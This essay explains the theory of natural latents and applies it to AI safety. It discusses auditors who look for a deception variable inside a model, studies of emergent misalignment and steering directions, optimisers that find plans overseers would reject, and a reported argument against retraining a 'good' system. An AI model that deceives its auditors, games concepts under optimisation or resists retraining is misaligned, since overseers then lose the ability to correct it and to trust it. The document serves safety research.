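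The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of two well-separated regions, each with a vast number of molecules. Each region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates nearly always match, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Chaos has removed the other correlations between the regions, so the temperature also approximately mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition and do not calculate the errors. The example assumes the agents are uncertain about the temperature. For an agent who already knew the temperature exactly, the two regions would be independent, and the only natural latent between them would be a constant.

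### The translation theorem

The proof starts by showing that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be any mediator and *R* any redundant variable, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Given the value of Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they have a single possible value, because otherwise learning one would reveal the other. So each value of Λ leaves only one possible value of *R*, which means that *R* is a function of Λ.

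If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of any mediator that Bob might use. If Bob's latent is also natural, then by the same argument it is a function of Alice's. Each latent is then a function of the other, so a given pair of observables can have only one natural latent, apart from relabelling.

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose that her latent is a mediator and that every mediator Bob could choose determines it. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are both mediators, so Bob could choose either one, and Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. Her latent is therefore redundant, and a redundant mediator is a natural latent.

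A reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the converse must assume Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of any variable but carries no information.

### One shared bit

Suppose there are two observables, each consisting of two bits. One coin toss sets the first bit of both observables. The second bit is noise, set by a separate toss for each observable. The shared first bit is a natural latent, because it can be read from either observable and the observables are independent given its value.

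Suppose Alice's latent is the shared bit and Bob's is all of *X*₁, including the noise. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations. Bob can get Alice's latent from his own by ignoring the noise, as the theorem guarantees, but Alice can't get Bob's because hers doesn't include the noise. So when only one latent is natural, the theorem guarantees translation in only one direction.

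The result also depends on how the agents divide the four bits into two observables. Suppose another pair of agents assigns the four bits the same probabilities but puts both copies of the shared bit into one observable and both noise bits into the other. These observables are independent, so their natural latent is a constant.

### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

Now let each of the two observables be a fair bit, and let the bits agree 90% of the time. Both are 0 in 45% of cases, both are 1 in 45%, and each of the two ways they can differ occurs in 5%.

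A redundant variable must satisfy *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for all four combinations of the bits, because all four can occur. This requires *f*₁(0) = *f*₂(0), *f*₁(0) = *f*₂(1) and *f*₁(1) = *f*₂(0). All the values are then the same, so only a constant is redundant. But a constant does not explain why the bits usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent. The same reasoning shows that two dependent observables have no exact natural latent if every combination of their values is possible.

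The documentation of dit, a software package for information theory, describes redundancy as a game. Each player sees one observable. Without communicating, the players must all write down the same symbol, while varying it as much as they can from round to round. With the 90% bits, the only way to guarantee that they match is to write one fixed symbol in every round.

Alice and Bob can still predict these bits perfectly well. Alice's model is that nature tosses a coin for *X*₁ and copies the result into *X*₂ with a 10% chance of error. Bob's model is that nature tosses the coin for *X*₂ and copies it into *X*₁ with the same chance of error. Alice's latent is *X*₁ and Bob's is *X*₂, and each is a mediator. Their predictions are identical, but their latents differ in 10% of cases. Someone who knows Bob's latent is still uncertain about Alice's by

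0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits,

out of the one bit that hers contains. This quantity is the conditional entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's. It would be zero if Bob's latent determined hers, and one bit if the two were unrelated.

A third agent could use a hidden bit that each observable copies with an error rate of about 5.3%, and its predictions would be exactly the same. *X*₁, *X*₂ and the hidden bit are three different explanations of the same agreement, and more data would not favour one over another.

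*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) uses this example to connect natural latents with two older measures in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people, each seeing one observation, could both extract with certainty. Here the answer is 0 bits. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must contain to explain the whole connection between the two observations. Here the answer is 0.873 bits, which is exactly what the hidden bit contains about them. The mutual information, which is how much one observation tells you about the other, lies in between at 0.531 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal. If two bits are identical except that a fresh coin toss replaces the second 1% of the time, their mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the extractable information falls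 from one bit to zero.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Since a little noise rules out exact natural latents, the theorem would have few uses without an approximate version. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a mediator Λ falls short by the mutual information that remains between *X*₁ and *X*₂ once Λ is known, ε_med. They measure how far a redundant variable *R* falls short by the uncertainty about *R* that remains after seeing one observable, ε_red, using the worse of the two observables. The uncertainty about *R* that remains for someone who knows Λ then satisfies

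*H*(*R* | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, Alice's latent *X*₁ has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, so the bound is 0.938 bits. This guarantees almost nothing, because her latent contains only one bit. Adding the separate redundancy errors for the two observables gives 0 + 0.469 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's. With 1% noise, the same calculation gives about 0.045 bits, so the two latents are nearly interchangeable.

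In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely at the start. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority result, because the batches give different majorities only when the coin is close to fair. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. Knowing the bias must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, or 0.058 if one tracks the two redundancy errors separately.

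The majority result is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of mutual information between the two batches. The exact bias is a good mediator, but it is not redundant because no finite batch determines it. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), a second batch of the same size adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. This is because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate.

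That essay also derives a general rule. Call the information about Λ that *X*₂ adds for someone who has seen *X*₁ the remainder in *X*₂, and define the remainder in *X*₁ in the same way. For any latent and any two observables,

sum of the two remainders = (information in Λ about both observables) − (mutual information of *X*₁ and *X*₂) + ε_med.

A latent that explains all the agreement between the observables has ε_med = 0, and its remainders total the information it contains beyond what the observables share. For the 90% bits, the hidden bit has total remainders of 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, and no other mediator has a smaller total. Allowing some unexplained agreement makes the remainders smaller. If two observables follow bell curves and are almost identical, the best balance leaves about a fifth of a bit in each kind of error. Small imperfections therefore need not matter much when the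 observables share many bits, but they can overwhelm a concept that has only one.

Errors also add up as the number of observables grows. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by grouping observables, for example treating 1,000 die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each.

### Which premises concern the world

The theorem does not depend on description length, so it avoids the problem of choosing a reference machine. Alice and Bob may disagree completely about which hypotheses are simple, as long as they end up with the same predictions and use latents that mediate. This is an advance on arguments that start from a shared simplicity bias. But the result still depends on the learners, because the theorem's premises include conditions on their predictions and latents, as the following list shows.

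| Premise | What it concerns | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The observables have a natural latent | The world, as both agents predict it | No latent gives Alice the guarantee, as with the 90% bits |
| Both agents give the observables the same probabilities | The learners and their data | Their natural latents may be very different |
| Both divide what they see into the same two observables | The learners, including their sensors | A natural latent for one division may not be natural for another |
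| Bob's latent mediates | Bob | He may use a constant, which contains no information about Alice's latent |
| Alice's latent is natural | Alice | Bob may use a mediator that does not determine hers |

Even the theorem's premise about the world concerns the world only indirectly, because the probabilities in the theorem are the agents' own. In a discussion of the online version, Wentworth and Lorell confirm that the agents need only believe that the observables are independent given their latents. If Alice and Bob both believe that two unrelated coins always match, the shared result is a natural latent in their model, although in reality the only natural latent between the coins is a constant. The actual world matters only through whatever made their predictions agree, which might be the merging of opinions.

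*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* likewise ties natural latents to an environment and to the data a learner receives from it. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so their observables differ from those people get from the physical world.

Many learners satisfy the condition that Bob's latent must mediate. Suppose a program receives *X*₁, compresses it into some internal state, and predicts *X*₂ from that state alone as well as is possible from *X*₁. The state then contains all the information in *X*₁ about *X*₂, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the state, and the state is a mediator. The program need not represent anything that a person would recognise as a cause. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ have a natural latent, it must be a function of the program's state.

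This is the theory's best evidence that the world can determine part of what a learner represents. But the result requires accurate prediction, and a learner can predict imperfectly or need to predict something else. For example, a chess program that never has to predict the weather need not contain a mediator between today's weather and tomorrow's.

### A function may exist without being usable

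Wentworth's imagined system that encrypts its inputs satisfies the theorem too. Encryption is one-to-one, so the encrypted version of *X*₁ is a mediator, just as *X*₁ is. Any natural latent is therefore a function of the encrypted state, but someone without the key might not be able to compute the latent from that state.

Translating between latents can also be hard because of the arithmetic involved. Suppose both observables show the same very large number, the product of two primes, with separate noise. Bob's latent is the number. In Alice's model, two primes are chosen and then multiplied, and her latent is the pair of primes. Both latents are natural, because every number has only one prime factorisation. Alice's latent can be turned into Bob's with one multiplication, but turning Bob's into Alice's requires factorising the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on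 an ordinary computer if the primes have several hundred digits. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but does not limit how hard it is to find or carry out.

The theorem also does not determine which variables the agents use to describe a natural latent, so it leaves open the question of axes that arises in work on identifiability. If two noisy pictures of the same disc are precise enough to reveal both its position and its size, then the pair of position and size is approximately natural. So is any one-to-one transformation of the pair, including the rotated variables *u* and *v*. Pairs of pictures that share only the disc's size help with this question too, because size is then natural and position is not.

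### Whether learners will use natural latents

The theorem does not force a learner to use a natural latent. In the shared-bit example, Bob keeps the noise from *X*₁ and predicts just as well. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that two agents could in principle have internal concepts with no faithful mapping between them, though its authors do not expect this.

Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to use natural latents because doing so saves resources. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to keep it and drop the rest. If Bob could store only one bit of *X*₁, he would have to keep the shared bit to predict *X*₂ as well as before. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that must keep working when it loses any one input. Wentworth and Lorell call these expectations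 intuitive and do not prove them. Limited memory and unreliable inputs are facts about learners and the demands on them, so this argument brings back an inductive bias, although a very common one.

The argument about memory doesn't show that learners will agree when there is no natural latent. In the example where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are bits that agree 90% of the time, one learner might have to predict *X*₂ from *X*₁, and another might have to predict *X*₁ from *X*₂. If each can store one bit, the first keeps *X*₁ and the second keeps *X*₂. Both use their memory optimally, but their latents differ in 10% of cases.

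There may also be too many natural latents. A reviewer of Wentworth's programme expected that weakening the definition enough to include a concept like "window" would also include a great many others, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which of them it used. A defender can answer that different latents are natural over different parts of the world, some much larger than others, so they can be ranked by how much they cover. But a learner with narrow goals might have no use for the highest-ranked ones.

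The same reviewer objected that one of Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas there are only finitely many windows. Natural latents address this better because they allow for approximation. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously". The objection still has some force, because the numerical example is about coins, not windows. To find out how close "window" is to being a natural latent, someone would have to specify the observables and estimate the errors, which the theorem alone does not do.

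### Agents who almost agree

The approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy but still assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell found that they could not simply relax this assumption. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that is supposed to copy a million random bits from *X*₁ to *X*₂. Alice gives a probability of 2^(−50), about one in a quadrillion, to the channel producing unrelated noise, and otherwise expects it to work. Bob gives the same probability to the channel working, and otherwise expects noise.

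The million bits are very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is very nearly one for Bob, because he expects *X*₁ and *X*₂ to have nothing in common. In each case the error is about a million times 2^(−50), or a billionth of a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, but Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. A larger channel widens this gap without increasing the divergence, so no useful general bound on the gap can depend only on the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar problem in neural networks.

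The example is less damaging for learners with plenty of shared experience. Fifty bits is little next to a million, but it is still a strong disagreement about whether the channel works. A single use would end that disagreement if the channel stays in the same condition. If all million bits matched, Bob would conclude that the channel works, because the probability of a coincidence is 2^(−1,000,000). Some commenters thought that natural latents ought to change abruptly in such cases, just as one decisive experiment can change which theory researchers use. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for a working and a broken channel, with a probability for each. Alice and Bob would then have the same two sets of concepts and disagree only about which one applied. That seems the most natural reading of the example, but the theorem as it stands does not cover agents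 of this kind.

Wentworth and Lorell have tried several repairs. One uses a construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which builds a latent by drawing a new value for each observable from its probability given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still have very different probabilities, but the agents nearly agree about what each value implies for the observables, with a difference of about 100 bits instead of a million. This leads to a general bound, but it grows with the number of observables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) instead shows that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them. Wentworth and Lorell also say that a version based on Solomonoff's theory tolerates approximate agreement.

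The guarantee of translation is also weaker for stochastic latents, which contain some randomness of their own, such as the exact bias of a coin. These latents are more common than deterministic ones, but redundancy means only that each observable contains everything the other reveals about the latent, not that each observable determines it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with errors not much larger. The proof relied on the claim that resampling roughly preserves redundancy, and in October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof of this claim was wrong.

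*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) recovers the claim about resampling with a different measure of error, but this does not restore the original conclusion. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes Harwood and Gillen's continuing attempts to prove that conclusion, and Wentworth and Lorell have offered $500 for an answer. The essay on exact prices claims to settle the case where all the variables are normally distributed, but the *Introduction* to the same series says the real world is not even approximately like that.

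## Which learners a safety argument must cover

Nobody has to show that every possible learner would form a concept before relying on it for AI safety. An argument that depends on shared concepts involves at most four kinds of learner:

- the people who specify what an AI system should do and check whether it does it
- the system as its developers first trained it
- the same system after more training
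- its successors, which may have a different design and which the system may help to build.

Much of the dispute about natural abstractions does not matter here, because a safety argument does not have to cover tarantulas or aliens. But people have to decide whether to trust the argument before the last two kinds of learner on the list exist, so they cannot examine those learners' concepts first.

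### Arguments that need shared concepts

Some safety measures work whatever concepts a system has. Cutting a system off from the internet limits what it can do, as long as the barrier holds. Testing its behaviour requires only predictive convergence, because the system only has to give the answers people would want.

Reading a model's internals requires that the model and the people reading it have formed the same concepts. Suppose auditors check whether a system is deceiving its users by looking for an internal variable that tracks deception. If the system has no such variable, or spreads the information over twenty finer ones, the auditors may find nothing and wrongly conclude that it is honest. For a single audit, the safety argument has to cover only the people and the system as it is that day. If the auditors keep monitoring the variable as a permanent alarm, the argument also has to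 cover the system after more training.

Directing a system's search at a concept it shares with people, such as its representation of human values, requires more because the search may reach cases nobody anticipated. Leaving AI systems to align their own successors requires the most because the concept must then persist across the whole list.

An argument of this kind needs four conditions to hold:

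- Every learner that the argument covers has the concept.
- People can find the concept and translate it at a cost they can afford.
- It still matches the human concept on unfamiliar cases and under optimisation.
- It survives changes of sensors, goals, architecture and capability.

### Whether the concept is there

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, divides morality into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Researchers have used it to look for moral concepts inside language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that during pretraining, the first stage of learning from text, models come to separate these foundations internally much as people do when they label texts.

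*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a less human arrangement. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect each of six foundations in a model's internal vectors, which gave a direction for each foundation. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. So the model represents the foundations as related but distinct. The theory predicts that foundations about individuals, such as care and fairness, will group apart from those that bind communities together, such as loyalty. The researchers found no evidence of this grouping and attributed the arrangement to the statistics of the training text. But their test was weak, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

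These results suggest that today's models have moral concepts, but auditors can still pick out the wrong one. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a model's representation of whether a request is harmful differs from its representation of whether to refuse it. An auditor who compared refused requests with accepted ones might therefore find the refusal representation and mistake it for the harmfulness representation.

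The human concept of harm is broad, and it is unclear whether models have a single concept that is as broad. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. After researchers removed the weights a model relied on for one type of harmful answer, it also produced far fewer harmful answers of other types. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found different directions for different kinds of harm, with a clearer separation in more recent models. Both findings can be true if the kinds of harm are subdivisions of a broader concept.

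The people on the list also differ from one another. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the weight people give to each moral foundation varies between cultures and, in America, correlates with political attitudes. Anyone making a safety argument about "the human concept of good" therefore has to specify whose concept they mean.

### The cost of translation

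Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not limit how much computation translation takes. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, found a method that takes little computation and works for some pairs of models. Two models' internal vectors usually have different numbers of entries, so they can't be compared directly. Kim and Han gave every model the same 300 prompts and described each internal vector by its similarity to that model's own vectors for those prompts. Each model's concepts then become lists of 300 numbers, which can be compared across models.

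Kim and Han tested ten contrasts, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, on models from five families. For each contrast, they used 100 pairs of examples and took the average difference between the two sides as its direction. The directions in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average similarity of 0.79. They then translated the average refusal direction from four other families into Mistral and added it to Mistral's internal vectors. On one set of requests, the refusal rate was 46 percentage points higher with a strong push towards refusal than with an equal push away from it. Adding a random direction had little effect. Translating into a new model takes only 300 prompts and no labelled examples.

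Kim and Han chose the layer of each model at which the families agreed most, which raises the similarity scores. Some of their contrasts also mix the intended concept with something else. For example, they compared toxic online comments with news stories to study toxicity, so the shared direction may partly distinguish comments from news.

The fifth family, Gemma, had an average similarity of only 0.19 to the others. A classifier trained on the other four families identified which of the ten contrasts a prompt belonged to with 16% accuracy in Gemma, compared with about 83% in the other models and 10% for guessing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared how three models represent roles such as "ghost" or "consultant" and also found that Gemma differed. The main direction, which runs from fantastical characters to assistant-like roles, was much the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The third most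 important direction had a similarity of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it was almost unrelated to either. So a translation method that works on four families may fail on the next, and auditors would need to test it on each new model.

### Do different models share a representation of bad behaviour?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already has a general representation of bad behaviour, which any bad example strengthens. If different models shared this representation, auditors could learn to recognise it in one model and look for it in others.

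In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then gave each model 115 prompts. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting answers with stray code or references to insecure practices. Each model gave 4 such answers before the training. Afterwards, the number ranged from 43 for Gemma to 76 for Qwen.

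For each model, Syed defined the misalignment direction as the average internal vector after training minus the average before it. Subtracting this direction while the model answered reduced the stray code. To apply a direction from one family to another, Syed fitted a linear map between the two models' vectors on the same 115 prompts. Six of the twelve possible transfers between families worked, and the other six reduced the count by at most one answer. As a control, Syed repeated each successful intervention with random directions of the same size.

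| Source of the direction | Model it was applied to | Fewer stray-code answers, out of 115 | Was a random direction at least half as effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 51 | No |
| Qwen | Qwen | 38 | No |
| Ministral | Ministral | 38 | No |
| Gemma | Gemma | 21 | In one of four tries |
| Qwen | Llama | 46 | Yes |
| Gemma | Qwen | 43 | Yes |
| Qwen | Ministral | 25 | Yes |
| Gemma | Llama | 23 | Yes |
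| Gemma | Ministral | 20 | Yes |
| Ministral | Llama | 13 | Yes |

The direction usually mattered within a model, but between families a random direction did about as well as a translated one. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the families share a concept. Syed concludes that the translated directions probably worked by generally disrupting the receiving model. Without the random control, the study would have seemed to show that one model's misalignment direction can correct another's.

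The study does not rule out a concept shared by the families. Each vector has more than a thousand entries, so 115 prompts are consistent with many linear maps, and a better one might find a match. Stray code is also a poor measure of harmful intent. Syed also trained a Qwen model on secure code and found no change in its vectors. This is surprising because *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that training on either secure or insecure code moved larger Qwen models a long way back towards their state before instruction training. Someone should therefore repeat Syed's check.

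The evidence of sharing is better for models with a common origin. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of one Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 of its attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another, by how far each moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of any head appearing in all three would be about one in 1,100.

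Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random sets of heads reduced it much less, though the test used only nine prompts. The three copies began with identical weights, so they may share these heads because they inherited them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model with another origin would share them too.

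### Fifty candidates

Concepts that agree on ordinary cases can still disagree on the cases that an optimiser selects. Suppose people and an AI system each have a concept of an acceptable plan, and people would reject 10% of the plans that the system's concept approves if they fully understood them. It matters less if the system's concept rejects plans that people would accept, because the system then only misses some good plans.

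If the system considers one approved plan, the chance that people would reject it is 10%. If it considers 50 independent approved plans, the chance that people would reject at least one is

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%.

Whether the system chooses such a plan depends on what else it is optimising. If it picks at random, the risk is still 10%. But suppose it picks the approved plan that uses the fewest resources, and bad plans always use fewer because they skip a precaution that its concept ignores. It will choose a bad plan whenever there is one, which is 99.5% of the time. In a less extreme case, the scores of good and bad plans follow bell curves of the same width, and the bad ones score one standard deviation better on average. The best of the 50 plans is then bad about 45% of the time.

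Reducing the rate of disagreement helps, but the rate has to become very low. The chance of at least one bad plan among 50 stays below 1% only if people would reject no more than about one approved plan in 5,000. With a million plans, the limit is about one in 100 million.

The calculation assumes the plans are independent. If all 50 were slight variations on one idea, people might reject all or none of them, and the risk would be closer to 10%. People could also check the plan the system selects. That protects them if they understand it, but the argument then relies on their judgement instead of the shared concept.

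Some evidence, including adversarial examples, suggests that agreement weakens on harder cases. Kim and Han's classifier for harmful requests scored a harmful request above a harmless one about 95% of the time on familiar types of request. On another set it did so 81% of the time, partly because some of the harmless requests were borderline, such as one for a story whose main character uses heroin. People might disagree about such requests too, so the models' concepts may not explain the whole drop.

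Training is also a form of optimisation, and it can work against an attempt to control a concept. Drake and Eberstadt trained a Qwen model on bad medical advice while pushing its internal vectors away from the misaligned direction. The direction mattered, as they expected, but the rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Random pushes did not raise it. They suggest that training compensated for the push by strengthening the trait. Removing the same direction from a larger model after training roughly halved the rate. So auditors could correctly identify a relevant concept and still make the system worse by using it during training.

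### After more training, and in successors

More training can change what a concept corresponds to inside the same system. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen models on insecure code and on three kinds of harmful advice, and calculated a misaligned direction for each. The directions from repeating the code training with different random seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, while those from different kinds of training data had similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27. These figures correct for the tendency of all of a model's vectors to point partly the same way. Without the correction, the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice would be 0.57 instead of 0.04. A detector built from the direction for one kind of bad training could therefore miss most of the change that another kind produces.

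The training method also mattered. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, whereas full fine-tuning changes all of them. On the same insecure code, LoRA moved a model with 32 billion weights towards the misaligned direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved it away from that direction, and 0.3% were misaligned. With the smallest possible addition, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned, but models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2%. Tests on the smaller models would not have predicted how the larger one responded.

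Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a single stable condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, because the models' vectors drifted back and forth whether behaviour was improving or worsening. It suggests that some of the apparent misalignment comes from the datasets and evaluation methods. If so, studies of emergent misalignment are an unreliable guide to how models represent good and bad.

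Capability might also change concepts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that most models gave more weight to care and fairness than people do, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. This is a difference in judgement, and the models might have the same moral concepts as people but weigh them differently. The difference would still affect the choices of a system that chose plans by its own moral judgement.

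An older concept sometimes still works for a more capable learner. If recent models divide harm into finer categories that all fall within the earlier one, an alarm for harm in general may keep working. But the colour and shape keys showed that a learner with slightly more capacity can switch to an unrelated abstraction. Nobody can tell in advance which a successor will do, so each successor needs a new test.

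### When the cause of convergence matters

Auditors can measure whether an existing system's concepts match human ones without knowing what causes the match. The cause matters for systems they cannot yet examine, because it determines which changes will preserve the match.

Several changes that developers have made or might make would reduce what people and AI systems have in common:

| Change | What they would share less |
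|---|---|
| More training on the results of the system's own actions | Human descriptions of the world, and human goals |
| More training text written by other models | Direct contact with human writing |
| Learning from scientific instruments as well as photographs and text | Human senses and human scale |
| A new kind of architecture | The biases that human and artificial networks happen to have in common |
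| A different method of fine-tuning | The internal changes that a given dataset produces |

Drake and Eberstadt note that the text used for pretraining may already contain writing by other AI models. A concept that a new model learns from that writing may still be human in origin, but the new model will also learn any distortion in the older model's version.

Shared data and architecture may be enough for an argument about one system over a short period, as long as its developers keep them fixed. A system that keeps working for people also has to predict them, so it has reason to keep representing what they want even if its design changes. The same pressure would make one player on the shared pixel board learn the other's categories. But the pressure depends on the system's work, so a successor that manages other machines would have less reason to represent human wants accurately.

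### Have models learned what "good" means?

These conditions are hardest to judge for the concept of goodness. Claude Opus 3, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, has led some people to believe that training can find a general, and perhaps natural, concept of good. According to the post that proposed the convergent abstraction hypothesis, if the concept is natural in a strong sense, training a capable enough learner on human data could bring it close to real goodness. In that case, handing more decisions to AI systems would be safer, and refusing to do so would carry its own risk, because people might retrain a good system to serve narrower interests.

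The other possibility is that models acquire the concept only under conditions like today's. Their idea of goodness might then agree with the human one in many cases and differ in others, as image classifiers' concepts do. A model could sincerely try to be good and still go wrong once people relied on its concept for important decisions or optimised strongly against it. The post therefore treats further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as a danger to the concept, and argues against handing control to AI systems. It leaves open which possibility is true.

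One reader of the post thought that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as a social primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, human cultures would share the concept of good, but intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. Another reader replied that instincts differ from concepts. People have concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism without being complete egoists or altruists, so an AI system might likewise understand human goodness without having human instincts. The reply is convincing that a system could have the concept, but it also implies that having the concept does not make a system act on it.

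Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. He estimated the chance that these things are natural abstractions, and that his hypothesis is broadly right, at about 70%, and later at 85% or more. He is less sure about human values mainly because they vary so much between cultures. A system could still be safe if human values are not natural abstractions, but someone would have to specify what it should do about the trees and the people.

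Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, once wrote that the contents of GPT-3 were probably "incredibly alien". More recently he said that he would expect an AI system's concepts to resemble human ones in the parts that only predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expects much larger differences where a concept involves facts about the thinker's own mind, as "easy to understand" does. Easiness is not a property of the environment, and a system with nothing like human effort might have no such concept.

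People are part of the system's environment, and a system that teaches or persuades them has to predict what they will find easy, so it could learn easiness as a fact about them. Some tasks might also be easier than others for the system itself, since every computation takes time and energy. But a system that judged easiness by its own use of time and energy would be wrong about people. This error would matter in a task such as writing an explanation that its overseers can follow.

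Goodness is like easiness in that what people call good depends partly on human feelings. A language model has to predict what people will say about right and wrong, which pushes it to represent their moral judgements. This does not ensure that it represents what they would conclude about a case they had never considered. Its representation may match their conclusions on nearly everything people have written about but differ on an unusual plan, which is the kind of case an optimiser can find.

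Before handing over control, researchers could partly check for such differences by having a system search for cases that a model calls good but that people would reject on reflection. They would record how many candidates the system examines before it finds one. If people examined 5,000 independent candidates and rejected none, the rate of disagreement on candidates of that kind would very probably be below 0.06%. The result would not cover cases that people are unable to judge or that only a more powerful search would find. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after further training and for each successor.
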